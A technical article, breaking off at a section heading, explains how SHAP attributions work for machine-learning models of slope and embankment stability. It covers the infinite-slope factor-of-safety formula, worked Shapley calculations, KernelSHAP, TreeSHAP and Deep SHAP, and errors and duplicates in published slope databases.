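# Using SHAP to explain machine-learning predictions of slope and embankment stability

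## Slope stability calculations and the models trained to predict them

In geotechnical engineering, slope stability analysis estimates whether a body of soil or rock will stay in place or slide. Engineers apply it to natural hillsides, the sides of excavations, and embankments, which are banks of placed soil that carry roads and railways or hold back water. The established methods use equations of statics. Over the past two decades, and much faster since 2019, researchers have also trained machine-learning models for the task. They fit a model to the properties and stability of many slopes, then use it to predict the stability of a new one. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides each prediction among the properties used to make it, so an engineer can see, for example, how much of a low prediction comes from steepness and how much from water.

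To judge such a division one needs a rough idea of what it ought to look like, and that idea comes from soil mechanics.

### How a slope slides

A slope fails by sliding when the soil above some surface inside it moves downhill as a mass. The weight of the mass produces a shear stress along that surface, a force per unit area that acts along the surface instead of pressing into it. The soil can resist up to a limit, its shear strength s, which engineers usually write with the Mohr-Coulomb criterion:

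s = c + (σ − u) tanφ

Here σ is the normal stress, which presses the two sides of the surface together, and u is the water pressure in the soil's pores. Cohesion c is the strength that remains when nothing presses on the surface. The friction angle φ determines how quickly strength increases with normal stress. Pore water carries part of the load without adding friction, so the friction term uses σ − u.

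The factor of safety (FS) is the available shear strength divided by the shear stress required for equilibrium. A slope with an FS of 1 is about to fail. Designers require an FS above 1 because they know the strength and water pressure only approximately, and because a margin keeps deformations small. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Slope Stability* (2003), a design manual, sets a minimum of 1.5 for the downstream slope of a new earth dam under long-term seepage and 1.3 at the end of construction.

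### The long-slope formula and the six inputs

The stability calculation takes only a few lines for a long uniform slope at angle β to the horizontal, with a possible slip surface parallel to the ground at vertical depth z. Morgenstern and Sangrey work through this case in *Methods of Stability Analysis* because its mechanics carry over to harder ones. Each vertical slice of width b is like its neighbours, so the forces on its two sides cancel, leaving only its weight and the reaction at its base.

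The slice weighs γzb, where γ is the unit weight of the soil. Its base is longer than b, because the base slopes: b/cosβ. The part of the weight that acts along the base is γzb sinβ, and the part that presses into it is γzb cosβ. Dividing each by the length of the base gives the two stresses:

τ = γz sinβ cosβ

σ = γz cos²β

The pore-pressure ratio ru expresses the water pressure as a fraction of the weight of soil above the point, per unit area, so u = ru γz. Put σ and u into the strength equation, divide by τ, and the result is

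FS = c/(γz sinβ cosβ) + (tanφ/tanβ)(1 − ru/cos²β)

The first term is the contribution of cohesion and the second that of friction.

A dry slope with β = 25°, z = 3 m, c = 5 kPa, φ = 30° and γ = 19 kN/m³ has a cohesion term of 0.23 and a friction term of 1.24, so FS is 1.47. With the soil skeleton unchanged, raising ru to 0.31 reduces the friction term to 0.77 and FS to 1.00. If the water table rises to the ground surface and the water seeps parallel to the slope, ru reaches about 0.42 and FS falls further, to 0.83.

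Most of the machine-learning studies describe a slope by six inputs, five of which appear in the formula. Higher cohesion and a higher friction angle raise FS. In the gentle slopes to which the formula applies, a steeper angle lowers both terms. A higher ru lowers only the friction term. In dry soil without cohesion, FS reduces to tanφ/tanβ, so a heap of dry sand can stand no steeper than its friction angle.

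Whether heavier soil is less stable depends on what is held constant. A higher unit weight increases both the downslope force and the normal force on the slip surface, and the two effects cancel in the friction term. With ru held at 0.31, raising γ from 19 to 21 kN/m³ in the example lowers FS from 1.00 to 0.98, through the cohesion term only. If the water pressure is instead held at 17.7 kPa, the same increase in γ raises FS to 1.02, because ru falls as the soil gets heavier. In general, raising γ at fixed u increases FS only if u tanφ is larger than c.

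The sixth input, the slope height H, does not appear because the long slope has no top or bottom, and the depth z takes its place. In a slope of finite height, a taller face allows deeper slip surfaces, where the shear stress is larger but the cohesion is the same.

Abou-Samra and Silvestri (2024), in *Stability of long uniform slopes in cohesionless soils with seepage*, accept the infinite-slope approximation where the slip surface is shallow compared with the length of the slope, as when a weathered layer lies on stronger ground. They also describe what can happen near the ends, using the example of a row of piles that was built to stop a landslide above a highway and failed. The designers had calculated a factor of safety of about 1.7 from the forces at the upper end of a slide, but the piles stood near the lower end, where the soil pushes much harder. Recalculated for that position, the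 factor was about 0.9.

### Curved slip surfaces

In fairly uniform soil, deeper slides tend to follow a curve, often close to a circular arc. Limit-equilibrium methods assume a slip surface, divide the soil above it into vertical slices and solve for the factor of safety (FS) that puts the slices in equilibrium. Because neighbouring slices differ, the forces between them do not cancel, and statics alone cannot determine them. For n slices, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers counts 5n − 2 unknowns but only 3n equations, so thirty slices give 148 unknowns and 90 equations.

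Each method closes the gap with its own assumptions. The simplified Bishop method applies only to circular slip surfaces. It ignores the shear forces between slices and does not enforce horizontal equilibrium. The Morgenstern-Price method works for surfaces of any shape and satisfies every condition of equilibrium. It assumes that the shear force X and the normal force E between neighbouring slices are related by X = λ f(x) E. The analyst chooses the function f(x), and the solution gives λ and FS. Morgenstern and Sangrey report that FS is rather insensitive to this choice as long as it is physically admissible. A computer program then repeats the calculation for many trial surfaces and keeps the lowest FS, which belongs to the critical surface.

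In these calculations, the cohesion c, unit weight γ and height H of a uniform slope affect FS only through the ratio γH/c, so doubling both cohesion and height does not change FS. A model given c, γ and H as separate inputs has to learn this relationship from examples, and a method that assigns credit to each input separately divides the effect of the ratio among the three.

The single pore-pressure ratio (ru) recorded for a slope is also a simplification. Where the water table lies below the surface, ru is zero above the water table and increases with depth below it, so the recorded value is an average.

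### What is different about an embankment

An embankment consists of compacted fill, which is usually more uniform than natural ground, and its difficulties often lie in the ground underneath. A stiff fill and the soft clay beneath it may reach their peak strengths at different times, in which case a calculation that adds the two peaks overstates the resistance. FS generally falls as the contractor raises the embankment, so the end of construction is usually the critical short-term condition. Afterwards, the clay drains under the load and gains strength. An excavation, by contrast, weakens with time as pore pressures recover.

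The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers also requires designers to account for loads from vehicles, structures and stored materials on the slope. A reservoir supports the face it rests against. When the operator lowers the water quickly, the face loses that support immediately, while low-permeability soil stays full of water under pressure. The Corps' manual requires an FS of only 1.1 to 1.3 in this condition, provided that it is rare.

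The six usual inputs include none of this. They give one cohesion and one friction angle for the fill and foundation together, and they omit traffic and reservoir level. Even a dataset built for road embankments may leave out the loads. *Simplified and Rapid Modeling of Road Embankments Slope Safety Factor* (Alqawasmeh, 2025) uses 276 results from finite-element programs, which compute stresses and deformations throughout the soil. Each result has ten inputs, including stiffness and moisture content but not pore pressure or traffic load. SHAP divides a prediction only among the model's inputs, so it cannot attribute any part of the prediction to these missing factors.

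### Why engineers train models

Formulas and solvers can already calculate FS, so the usual reason for training a model is speed. A surrogate, which is a model fitted to a solver's results, returns an FS in milliseconds. Teodoru, Amelio and colleagues (2026), in *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates*, list uses for this speed, including screening whole regions and design tools that respond as the engineer moves a slider.

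Uncertainty about the ground creates the largest demand for slope stability calculations. Soil properties vary from place to place, and a site investigation samples only a few points. Engineers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they generate thousands of possible versions of the ground at random, analyse each, and count how many fail. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) cites one such calculation that took 60,000 finite-element analyses and roughly 500 hours, or half a minute per analysis. Training a surrogate model also requires solver runs. According to the same paper, published surrogates for slope reliability and related work have used between a few hundred and 100,000.

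The argument is weaker for simple slopes. An engineer with one well-described slope can run the solver directly, and for a dry uniform slope the solver needs so little computation that Teodoru and colleagues ran it 30,250 times for a single study. Alqawasmeh raises a different objection, that routine practice needs equations an engineer can work by hand, which complicated models do not supply. That study instead fits penalised linear regressions, whose coefficients can be inspected without any further method.

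Some machine-learning models for slopes predict the factor of safety (FS), and others classify a slope as stable or failed. *Machine Learning in the Stochastic Analysis of Slope Stability* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) organises its review of 159 studies around these two tasks. The choice between them depends largely on the data. Records of real slopes give only the outcome, because nobody can measure FS in the field. A standing slope shows only that its FS exceeds 1, and a slope in the act of failing has an FS of 1 by definition. Any other FS value in a training table was calculated and depends on the assumptions of that calculation.

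A classifier trained on such records is closer to observation, but it predicts a probability of failure rather than FS. Slopes with FS of 1.1 and 2.5 are both recorded as "stable", and the predicted probability does not measure the margin between them. Charts explaining an FS prediction and a classification can therefore look alike even though their bars represent different quantities.

### How a tree ensemble predicts

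Researchers often use ensembles of decision trees for both jobs. A decision tree is a series of threshold questions, such as whether ru is above 0.25 and, if so, whether the slope is steeper than 35°. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds a number that is the tree's prediction for every slope that reaches it. The training algorithm picks the questions and thresholds that most reduce the error on the training slopes.

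A single tree makes crude predictions, so ensembles combine many trees. In a random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, each tree grows from a different random resample of the training slopes and considers a random selection of inputs at each question. The forest averages the trees' predictions. XGBoost, which Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, builds its trees in sequence. Each new tree fits the error left by the earlier ones, and the prediction is the starting value plus the outputs of all the trees. Suppose the starting value is an FS of 1.50, the first tree subtracts 0.20 because ru is high, and the second adds 0.08 because the cohesion is good. The running total is 1.38, and the third tree fits the remaining error.

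When XGBoost classifies slopes as stable or failed, it adds up log-odds. The log-odds of an outcome are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the other outcome. A total of 0 means the two outcomes are equally likely, and a total of 2 means the outcome has a probability of about 0.88.

Such a model differs from the long-slope formula in ways that affect its explanations. As an input varies, the model's output changes in steps, and it stays constant beyond that input's outermost thresholds. Ordinary training does not force the predicted FS to fall as ru rises. If the training slopes happen to show a different trend over some range of ru, the ensemble will reproduce it.

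The ensemble's predictions also come without an explanation. In the formula, an engineer can see that cohesion supplies 0.23 of the FS and friction the rest. In *Sensitivity analysis of slope stability based on eXtreme gradient boosting*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) trained XGBoost classifiers on 129 slopes with the six inputs. One of their tuned models has 1,066 trees, each up to two splits deep, for a total of up to 3,198 thresholds. Reading them all would not show an engineer why the model classified a particular slope as unstable.

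One response is to train an interpretable model. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) uses a boosted model in which each input, or pair of inputs, has its own curve or surface that an engineer can inspect, though ordinary XGBoost performed better on the same data. The other response is to keep the ensemble and explain its predictions afterwards.

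### Explaining the model and explaining the slope

An attribution is the share of one prediction that a method credits to one input. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, based on how much each player adds to the possible groups of other players. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted this rule to prediction models as SHAP, treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as the proceeds. SHAP starts from a base value, which is the model's average output over a reference set of slopes. The attributions for a given slope add up to the difference between its prediction and the base value.

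SHAP values divide a model's output among its input features. That output depends on the training data, what the model learned from them, and, for a surrogate, the solver that generated those data. SHAP does not correct errors in any of these, so an attribution can be calculated exactly and still mislead about the slope.

Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) reports an XGBoost prediction that broke a physical rule about groundwater depth. SHAP gave groundwater depth a contribution of −0.12 in log-odds, the smallest of the four, and gave the distance to the nearest free face, such as a river bank, +1.67. SHAP described the model correctly, but an engineer looking at the chart would have found the faulty prediction sensible.

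When Lin and colleagues varied the inputs in a conventional slope-stability program, heavier soil lowered stability. But the SHAP values for their model, which was trained on 129 records of real slopes, associated heavier soil with higher stability. The paper attributes this difference to SHAP misjudging the relation. However, SHAP values describe how a model uses its inputs, so the error may just as well be in the model or its training data.

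An engineer can investigate such a disagreement in a surrogate model by changing one input and rerunning the solver. This check isn't possible for a model trained on case histories, because nobody can rebuild a failed slope with lighter soil to see whether it stands.

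## How a Shapley value is calculated for one slope

The long-slope formula replaces a trained model in this example because it also takes inputs and returns an FS, and a reader can check each step with a calculator. The example compares two slopes with the same angle (β = 30°), unit weight (γ = 20 kN/m³) and depth to the slip surface (z = 3 m). The reference slope is dry, with c = 12 kPa and φ = 35°, and its FS is 1.675. The slope under study is weaker and wetter, with c = 6 kPa, φ = 30° and ru = 0.3, and its FS is 0.831. Shapley values divide the difference, −0.844, among the three inputs that differ.

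One way is to start from the reference slope and change the inputs one at a time, crediting each change in FS to the input that produced it. Unfortunately the credits depend on the order. Raising ru first takes FS from 1.675 to 1.190, a credit of −0.485. Raising it last takes FS from 1.231 to 0.831, a credit of only −0.400. Shapley's rule goes through every possible order and averages the credits. Three inputs have six orders:

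| Order of changes | FS at each stage | c | φ | ru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, φ, ru | 1.675 → 1.444 → 1.231 → 0.831 | −0.231 | −0.213 | −0.400 |
| c, ru, φ | 1.675 → 1.444 → 0.959 → 0.831 | −0.231 | −0.128 | −0.485 |
| φ, c, ru | 1.675 → 1.462 → 1.231 → 0.831 | −0.231 | −0.213 | −0.400 |
| φ, ru, c | 1.675 → 1.462 → 1.062 → 0.831 | −0.231 | −0.213 | −0.400 |
| ru, c, φ | 1.675 → 1.190 → 0.959 → 0.831 | −0.231 | −0.128 | −0.485 |
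| ru, φ, c | 1.675 → 1.190 → 1.062 → 0.831 | −0.231 | −0.128 | −0.485 |
| Average (from unrounded values) | | −0.231 | −0.170 | −0.443 |

The averages are the SHAP values. They add up to −0.844, and water pressure accounts for a little over half of that. They are measured from the base value, which is the FS of the reference slope, so a different reference slope would give different SHAP values.

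### Why friction and water share an effect

Cohesion receives −0.231 in every order because φ and ru do not appear in the term of the formula that contains c, so halving c halves that term whatever their values. This holds only while β, γ and z stay fixed, because they are in the term's denominator.

The friction angle φ and the pore-pressure ratio ru multiply each other in the second term. Reducing φ from 35° to 30° lowers FS by 0.213 in a dry slope but by 0.128 in the wet one, because water pressure has already removed part of the normal stress on which friction acts. Changing φ and ru one at a time from their reference values lowers FS by 0.213 and 0.485, or 0.698 in total, while changing them together lowers it by 0.613. The difference of +0.085 is their interaction. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs are changed gives each of the two half of it: −0.213 + 0.043 = −0.170 for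 φ, and −0.485 + 0.043 = −0.443 for ru, after rounding.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) defines SHAP interaction values, which report these parts separately. For this slope they would give φ a main effect of −0.213, ru a main effect of −0.485, and the pair an interaction of +0.085, which the method records as two equal halves. The ordinary SHAP value for ru, −0.443, combines its main effect with half the interaction, so an engineer who sees only that value cannot tell that ru's effect depends on φ. The value also differs from the effect of draining this slope, which would raise FS by 0.400.

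The equal split of the interaction between friction and water comes from treating all orders alike and has no basis in soil mechanics. As evidence that people find an equal split natural, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online participants a small decision tree in which a disease risk rose from 20 to 80 only when a patient had both fever and cough. The most common answer divided the 60 points equally. But the two symptoms have identical roles in that tree, so the result is weak evidence for a case like this one, where the two inputs differ physically and in the size of their effects.

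### The general formula

Writing out orders becomes tedious beyond three inputs, since six inputs have 720 of them. Many orders repeat the same step, though, and the usual formula groups them by which inputs have already changed:

a_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here a_i is the SHAP value of input i, M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. In the worked example, v(S) is the FS when the inputs in S have their values from the slope under study and the rest have their values from the reference slope. Papers on SHAP usually write the SHAP value as φ_i, which is unrelated to the friction angle.

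The second bracket is one step in the table, the change in output when input i joins those in S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the inputs ahead of i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind it, out of M! orders altogether. With three inputs the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other inputs, and 1/6 when it contains one. For the friction angle this gives

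a_φ = ⅓(1.462 − 1.675) + ⅙(1.231 − 1.444) + ⅙(1.062 − 1.190) + ⅓(0.831 − 0.959) = −0.170

as before.

The simplest value function takes the unknown inputs from a single reference slope. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, call the results baseline Shapley values. More often, analysts use a set of reference slopes. Repeating the calculation against each one and averaging the results gives interventional SHAP, which takes the unknown inputs from the reference slopes without regard to the known inputs. Conditional SHAP instead averages over values that tend to occur with the known inputs, so if weak soils in the data are usually wet, a low φ makes a high ru more likely. Both methods use the same formula for a_i but define v(S) differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree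 only when the inputs are statistically independent.

### What the formula guarantees

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the term "local accuracy" for the rule that SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the base value. This rule follows from the steps in the table, because the credits in every order must add up to the full change from 1.675 to 0.831.

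Two inputs that have the same effect in every subset receive equal credit, which is called symmetry. If ru in the slope under study were about 0.132 instead of 0.3, wetting the slope would reduce the friction term by the same proportion as the lower friction angle does, so the two inputs would have equal SHAP values.

Additivity means that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its SHAP values are the sums of theirs. The long-slope formula is a sum, so one can explain its cohesion and friction terms separately and add the results. The same works for the trees of an ensemble, which is why additivity matters so much for computing SHAP values. The name causes some confusion because the "additivity check" in the SHAP software tests local accuracy, not additivity.

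An input that the model does not use receives zero under interventional SHAP, since replacing its value never changes the output. Under conditional SHAP, it can receive a nonzero value if it is correlated with an input the model does use. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index, yet conditional values gave the index high importance because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. Similarly, if unit weight and cohesion rise together in the slope data, conditional SHAP could attribute part of the effect of cohesion to unit weight, even if the model does not use unit weight.

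A Shapley value can also be zero because the feature has the same value in the slope being explained as in the reference slope. In the worked example, the slope angle appears in both terms of the formula but gets no credit because both slopes have the same angle.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only the Shapley formula combines local accuracy with two further properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness gives zero to an input that is absent from the explanation. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every subset, its attribution does not fall. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) start from symmetry, additivity and zero credit for inputs without effect, and point out that dropping any of the three makes other divisions possible.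 The Shapley formula is therefore unique only if all of the properties are required. It is also unique only for a chosen value function, so interventional and conditional SHAP can both satisfy the theorem and still give different attributions for the same slope.

### How many evaluations it takes

The exact formula needs v(S) for every subset of the M inputs, which is 2^M values. The slope in the worked example needed eight. The six usual inputs need 64, the ten inputs of Alqawasmeh's road-embankment dataset need 1,024, and thirty inputs would need more than a billion. The number of model evaluations also grows in proportion to the number of reference slopes, so six inputs and 100 reference slopes require 6,400 evaluations, which take well under a minute at a few milliseconds each.

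Exact calculation is therefore practical for most slope models. The SHAP documentation recommends the software's enumeration routine for models with fewer than about 15 inputs that differ from the reference data, and the R package *kernelshap* returns exact values by default for up to eight inputs.

The formula works with any function that can be evaluated, including a finite-element solver as well as a machine-learning model. At half a minute per finite-element analysis, the rate in the Monte Carlo example above, 64 runs against one reference slope take 32 minutes. An engineer could therefore explain the solver's result for an important slope directly, without a surrogate.

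### KernelSHAP

When a model has too many inputs to evaluate every subset of them, KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of subsets. It works with any model because it uses only the model's outputs. Lundberg and Lee derived it by rewriting the Shapley formula as a regression. The regression fits the output for each subset as the base value plus one number for each input in the subset, and those numbers are the attributions.

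The regression returns Shapley values only if each subset has the right weight:

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. For six inputs the weight is 1/6 for subsets of one or five inputs, 1/24 for two or four, and 1/36 for three. For the empty subset and the full one it is infinite, which forces the fit to reproduce the base value and the prediction exactly.

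In the worked example, the six remaining subsets have equal weights of 1/3, and the fitted numbers are again −0.231, −0.170 and −0.443. The fit is imperfect because an additive rule cannot reproduce the interaction between φ and ru. It matches FS when only c changes, or when φ and ru both change but c does not. For the other four subsets it overestimates FS by 0.043, which is half the interaction.

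The regression gives exact Shapley values when it uses every subset of the inputs. When it uses only a sample of subsets, the estimates are correct on average but vary from run to run, and a larger sample reduces the variation. In tests by Chen and colleagues on XGBoost models, a version that pairs each sampled subset with its complement approached the exact values fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 inputs, while methods that concentrate their samples on the most variable inputs did better with 280 inputs.

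Sampling error should not be a problem for a slope model with six inputs, because the SHAP software by default allows 2,060 evaluations per prediction (twice the number of inputs plus 2,048) and six inputs have only 64 subsets. In larger models, KernelSHAP has by default kept only ten inputs since version 0.47, so five inputs in a model with fifteen may show zero only because they were not selected.

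The other approximation is to treat the inputs as independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, then assumed independence to make the calculation practical. As Kumar and colleagues point out, KernelSHAP therefore estimates interventional values. If strength and water pressure are correlated in the data, more samples will not make its estimates converge on the conditional values.

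### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP uses the structure of a tree ensemble to avoid sampling or enumerating feature subsets. Because Shapley values are additive, it can explain each tree separately and then combine the results. Its original version needs no separate reference data, because each tree already stores the number of training slopes that went down each branch.

Suppose that a tree first asks whether ru exceeds 0.25. Of 100 training slopes, 60 answer no and reach a leaf with FS 1.6. The tree asks the other 40 whether they are steeper than 35°: 30 are not, and reach a leaf with 1.2, while 10 are, and reach one with 0.8. Consider a slope with ru = 0.3 and β = 40°, for which the prediction is 0.8. When an input is known, TreeSHAP follows the slope's own branch. When it is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the numbers of training slopes:

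- nothing known: 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.40
- only ru known: 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.10
- only β known: 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.28
- both known: 0.80

Averaging over the two orders gives −0.39 for ru and −0.21 for β, which add up to 0.80 − 1.40.

An older shortcut, the Saabas method, uses only the order of questions in the tree. It credits ru with 1.10 − 1.40 = −0.30 and β with 0.80 − 1.10 = −0.30, which shifts credit from the upper question to the lower one. The SHAP software still offers this method as a fast approximation, with a warning that it places too much weight on lower questions. Lundberg and colleagues show that it also violates consistency. In their fever and cough example, they changed the tree so that cough alone added 10 to the risk. The Saabas credit for cough fell from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rose from 30 to 35.

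As TreeSHAP descends a tree, it tracks what proportion of all subsets would reach each leaf, rather than visiting the subsets one by one. It does this separately for each subset size because the Shapley weights depend on size. For M inputs and T trees with up to L leaves and D levels of splits, the computation grows as TLD² instead of TL2^M. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds, where enumeration would be infeasible. For a model like that of Lin and colleagues, with six inputs and trees two splits deep, TreeSHAP reduces the computation by a factor of about 16, which is useful for a whole dataset but hardly needed for one slope.

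The values from this version are exact for the averages taken from the tree, but those averages only approximate conditional ones. In the small tree above, the figure of 1.28 is calculated as if 60% of steep slopes have low ru, as in the whole dataset. The real proportion cannot be found from the tree because its low-ru branch does not split on steepness. If 10 of the 60 low-ru slopes were also steep, half of all steep slopes would have low ru. The average for β alone would then be 1.20, and the SHAP values would be −0.35 and −0.25.

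*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) added a version for interventional SHAP. It compares the slope being explained with one reference slope at a time. At each split in a tree, the algorithm follows one branch if both slopes fall on the same side and both branches if they don't. It then averages the results over the reference slopes, so the amount of computation grows with their number. The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000. Chen and colleagues class this method as free of bias and sampling variation for the reference slopes supplied.

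The software chooses between the two versions based on whether the user supplies reference data, which is optional. Two analysts explaining the same XGBoost prediction can therefore get different attributions if only one of them supplies it, so a published explanation should name the version. For an XGBoost classifier, the default attributions are in log-odds, so a value of −0.4 means a fall of 0.4 in the log-odds, not a fall of 40 percentage points in probability.

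### Deep SHAP

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. Deep SHAP explains such networks by working backwards from the output. For each unit, it divides the change in output between a reference slope and the slope under study by the change in input. It then multiplies these ratios back through the layers, as in the chain rule, to get each input's share. Lundberg and Lee built the method on an earlier one, DeepLIFT.

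Deep SHAP approximates each nonlinear function by a straight line between its values for the reference slope and the slope under study. Suppose a unit outputs its sum if positive and zero otherwise, and the sum is 0 for the reference slope. In the slope under study, higher cohesion adds 2 to the sum and higher ru subtracts 1, so the output is 1. The sum and the output have both risen by 1, so Deep SHAP assigns +2 to cohesion and −1 to ru. The exact calculation instead averages each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed. Raising ru first has no effect, because the output is already zero and cannot go lower, so cohesion receives +1.5 and ru −0.5.

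Both answers add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error in the approximate one. Averaging over more reference slopes does not necessarily remove the error. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 of them, but only to estimate the network's average output accurately. TreeSHAP makes the same kind of approximation when a user requests attributions in probability instead of log-odds, because the conversion is nonlinear. A network with six inputs does not need Deep SHAP, because an analyst can evaluate all 64 subsets of its inputs directly.

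## Preparing the data and the model before explaining it

Earlier decisions about the training data, the quantity to predict and how to test the model affect what an engineer can learn from SHAP values.

### Where the slope records come from

Most case-history studies draw on the same few slopes. Sah, Sheorey and Upadhyaya collected an early set of 46 for a 1994 paper. According to *Slope Stability Prediction Using k-NN-Based Optimum-Path Forest Approach* (2023), Lu and Rosenbaum trained a neural network on these slopes, and two more groups later fitted other models to them. Lin and colleagues took their 107 literature cases from Sah's paper, Lu and Rosenbaum's, and a third by Li and Wang, so at least two of their sources share slopes. They later extended their set to 449.

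Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Models for Slope Stability Classification of Circular Mode Failure*, list sixteen earlier studies that use the same six inputs and have between 19 and 444 slopes each. Their own database has 627 cases from six published tables. Five of those tables together have 1,335 rows, so the tables appear to overlap considerably. *The pre-trained explainable deep learning model with stacked denoising autoencoders* uses 530 cases from real slope records. Wang, Mitri and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble models for enhanced slope stability prediction*, compiled 897 cases, which they call the largest open-source slope database.

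More rows do not necessarily mean more slopes. Ma and colleagues print all 627 rows in an appendix, so anyone can check them. These five, all listed as stable, appear to be the same slope:

| Row | H (m) | β (°) | φ (°) | c (kPa) | γ (kN/m³) | ru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 19.98 | 30.02 | 4.95 | 17.98 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 | 5 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 251 | 8 | 19.981 | 30.015 | 4.95165 | 17.9772 | 0.3 |
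| 465 | 8 | 20 | 30 | 1.65 | 17.98 | 0.3 |
| 520 | 0.04 | 0.377 | 0.667 | 0.033 | 0.633 | 0.6 |

Row 2 is a rounded copy of row 1, and row 465 has a third of the cohesion. In row 520, somebody seems to have divided each input by the largest value in an earlier table, such as 28.44 kN/m³ for unit weight and 150 kPa for cohesion. Multiplying by those values gives the slope in row 1. A search for exact duplicates would keep all five rows.

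The 52 rows from 509 to 560 are on this 0-to-1 scale, although the column headings still give kN/m³, degrees and metres. As a result, the table's minimum unit weight is 0.492 kN/m³, about a twentieth that of water, and its minimum slope height is 18 mm. Ahmad, Tang and colleagues (2023) report the same two minima in *Stability risk assessment of slopes using logistic model tree*, where they trained a model on 627 cases from the same sources.

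In the rescaled rows, unit weight, friction angle and slope angle are all close to zero, which inflates the correlations between them. These rows account for about two thirds of the variance in unit weight. Ma and colleagues report correlations of about 0.7 among the three inputs, while the highest correlation in the 404-slope table of *Slope Stability Prediction Using k-NN-Based Optimum-Path Forest Approach* is 0.41.

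Other errors affect single inputs. Nearly all of rows 455 to 504 repeat earlier slopes with the cohesion divided by three, usually with the same outcome. A model trained on both versions learns that losing two thirds of the cohesion makes no difference, which tends to shrink the SHAP values for cohesion. In rows 576 to 625, ru is always exactly 0 or 1. A value of 1 would mean water carries the full weight of the soil and leaves no friction, yet one of these slopes is 170 m high and recorded as stable. The column probably shows only whether water was present. The highest friction angle in the table, 49.5°, is in a row where the cohesion equals the slope angle and the friction angle equals the height, so it is probably a height entered in the wrong column.

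At least nine pairs of rows have identical inputs and opposite outcomes. Some of these differences may be real, since the six inputs do not fully describe a slope, but no model using only these inputs can predict both rows of a pair correctly. The table also mixes soil with rock, and none of the inputs identifies the material. It includes a slope 511 m high in material with a unit weight of 27.3 kN/m³, which is heavier than ordinary soil, and banks less than 4 m high with a friction angle of zero, a usual assumption for clay under rapid loading.

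Cleaning the data helps, but it also affects the explanation. In *Analysis of Slope Stability Based on Four Machine Learning Models*, Zhang and Wei (2025) replaced missing water pressures (ru) with the average, deleted slopes whose FS seemed too high, and removed duplicates, which left 188 slopes. SHAP treats the filled-in ru values like measured ones. In *Evaluation and prediction of slope stability using machine learning approaches*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2021) name one outlier filter in the abstract and a different one in the methods section, so a reader cannot reconstruct the training set from the description.

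Onyelowe, Ebid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the slope behavior for geophysical flow prediction*, attribute their better results partly to removing unrealistic entries found in the literature. This is plausible given the state of the 627-row table, but removing unusual slopes can also make the test easier.

### Field outcomes and calculated outcomes

Field records do not always agree with mechanics. Row 176 of the table by Ma and colleagues is a dry slope 4 m high with no cohesion, a friction angle of 30° and a slope angle of 35°. Its FS should be tan 30°/tan 35°, or 0.82, but the table lists it as "stable". The real soil may have had a little cohesion that nobody measured. The same slope appears twice more, with ru at 0.25 and 0.29, and is also listed as stable. Other slopes in the table follow the same pattern, perhaps because compilers filled in missing water pressures in different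 ways. A model trained on rows like these learns that water has no effect.

Simulated databases avoid such contradictions because a solver calculates every outcome from the inputs. SAFE-LAND's *Deliverable 4.1 trustworthy AI models hydrogeological risk assessment* (2026), from an EU landslide project, describes models trained on more than 16,000 simulations with different slope geometries, soils and rainfall. The models predict FS, the depth of the sliding surface and the position of the water table, with an average accuracy above 94%.

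When the model is a surrogate for a stability solver, SHAP explains an approximation of a calculation that engineers already have. It can show where the surrogate differs from the solver, but not what the solver leaves out about real slopes.

Lin and colleagues strongly recommend using calculated labels for SHAP studies. They recalculated their 107 slopes in GeoStudio, a conventional slope-stability program, and retrained the model on the results. The model's explanations then came closer to GeoStudio's results, as expected, since the labels came from GeoStudio. The experiment suggests that a model can learn the main trends from about a hundred consistent examples, but it does not explain why the real slopes failed.

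When a table lists FS values for real slopes, those values are also calculated, and they usually come from many papers. *Meta-Analysis of 301 Slope Failure Calculations* covers 301 published FS values for 157 failed slopes. It emphasises that the soil strengths, water pressures and slip surfaces used in such calculations are all uncertain. A model trained on FS values from several papers therefore learns differences between their methods as well as between slopes.

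### Predicting FS or the probability of failure

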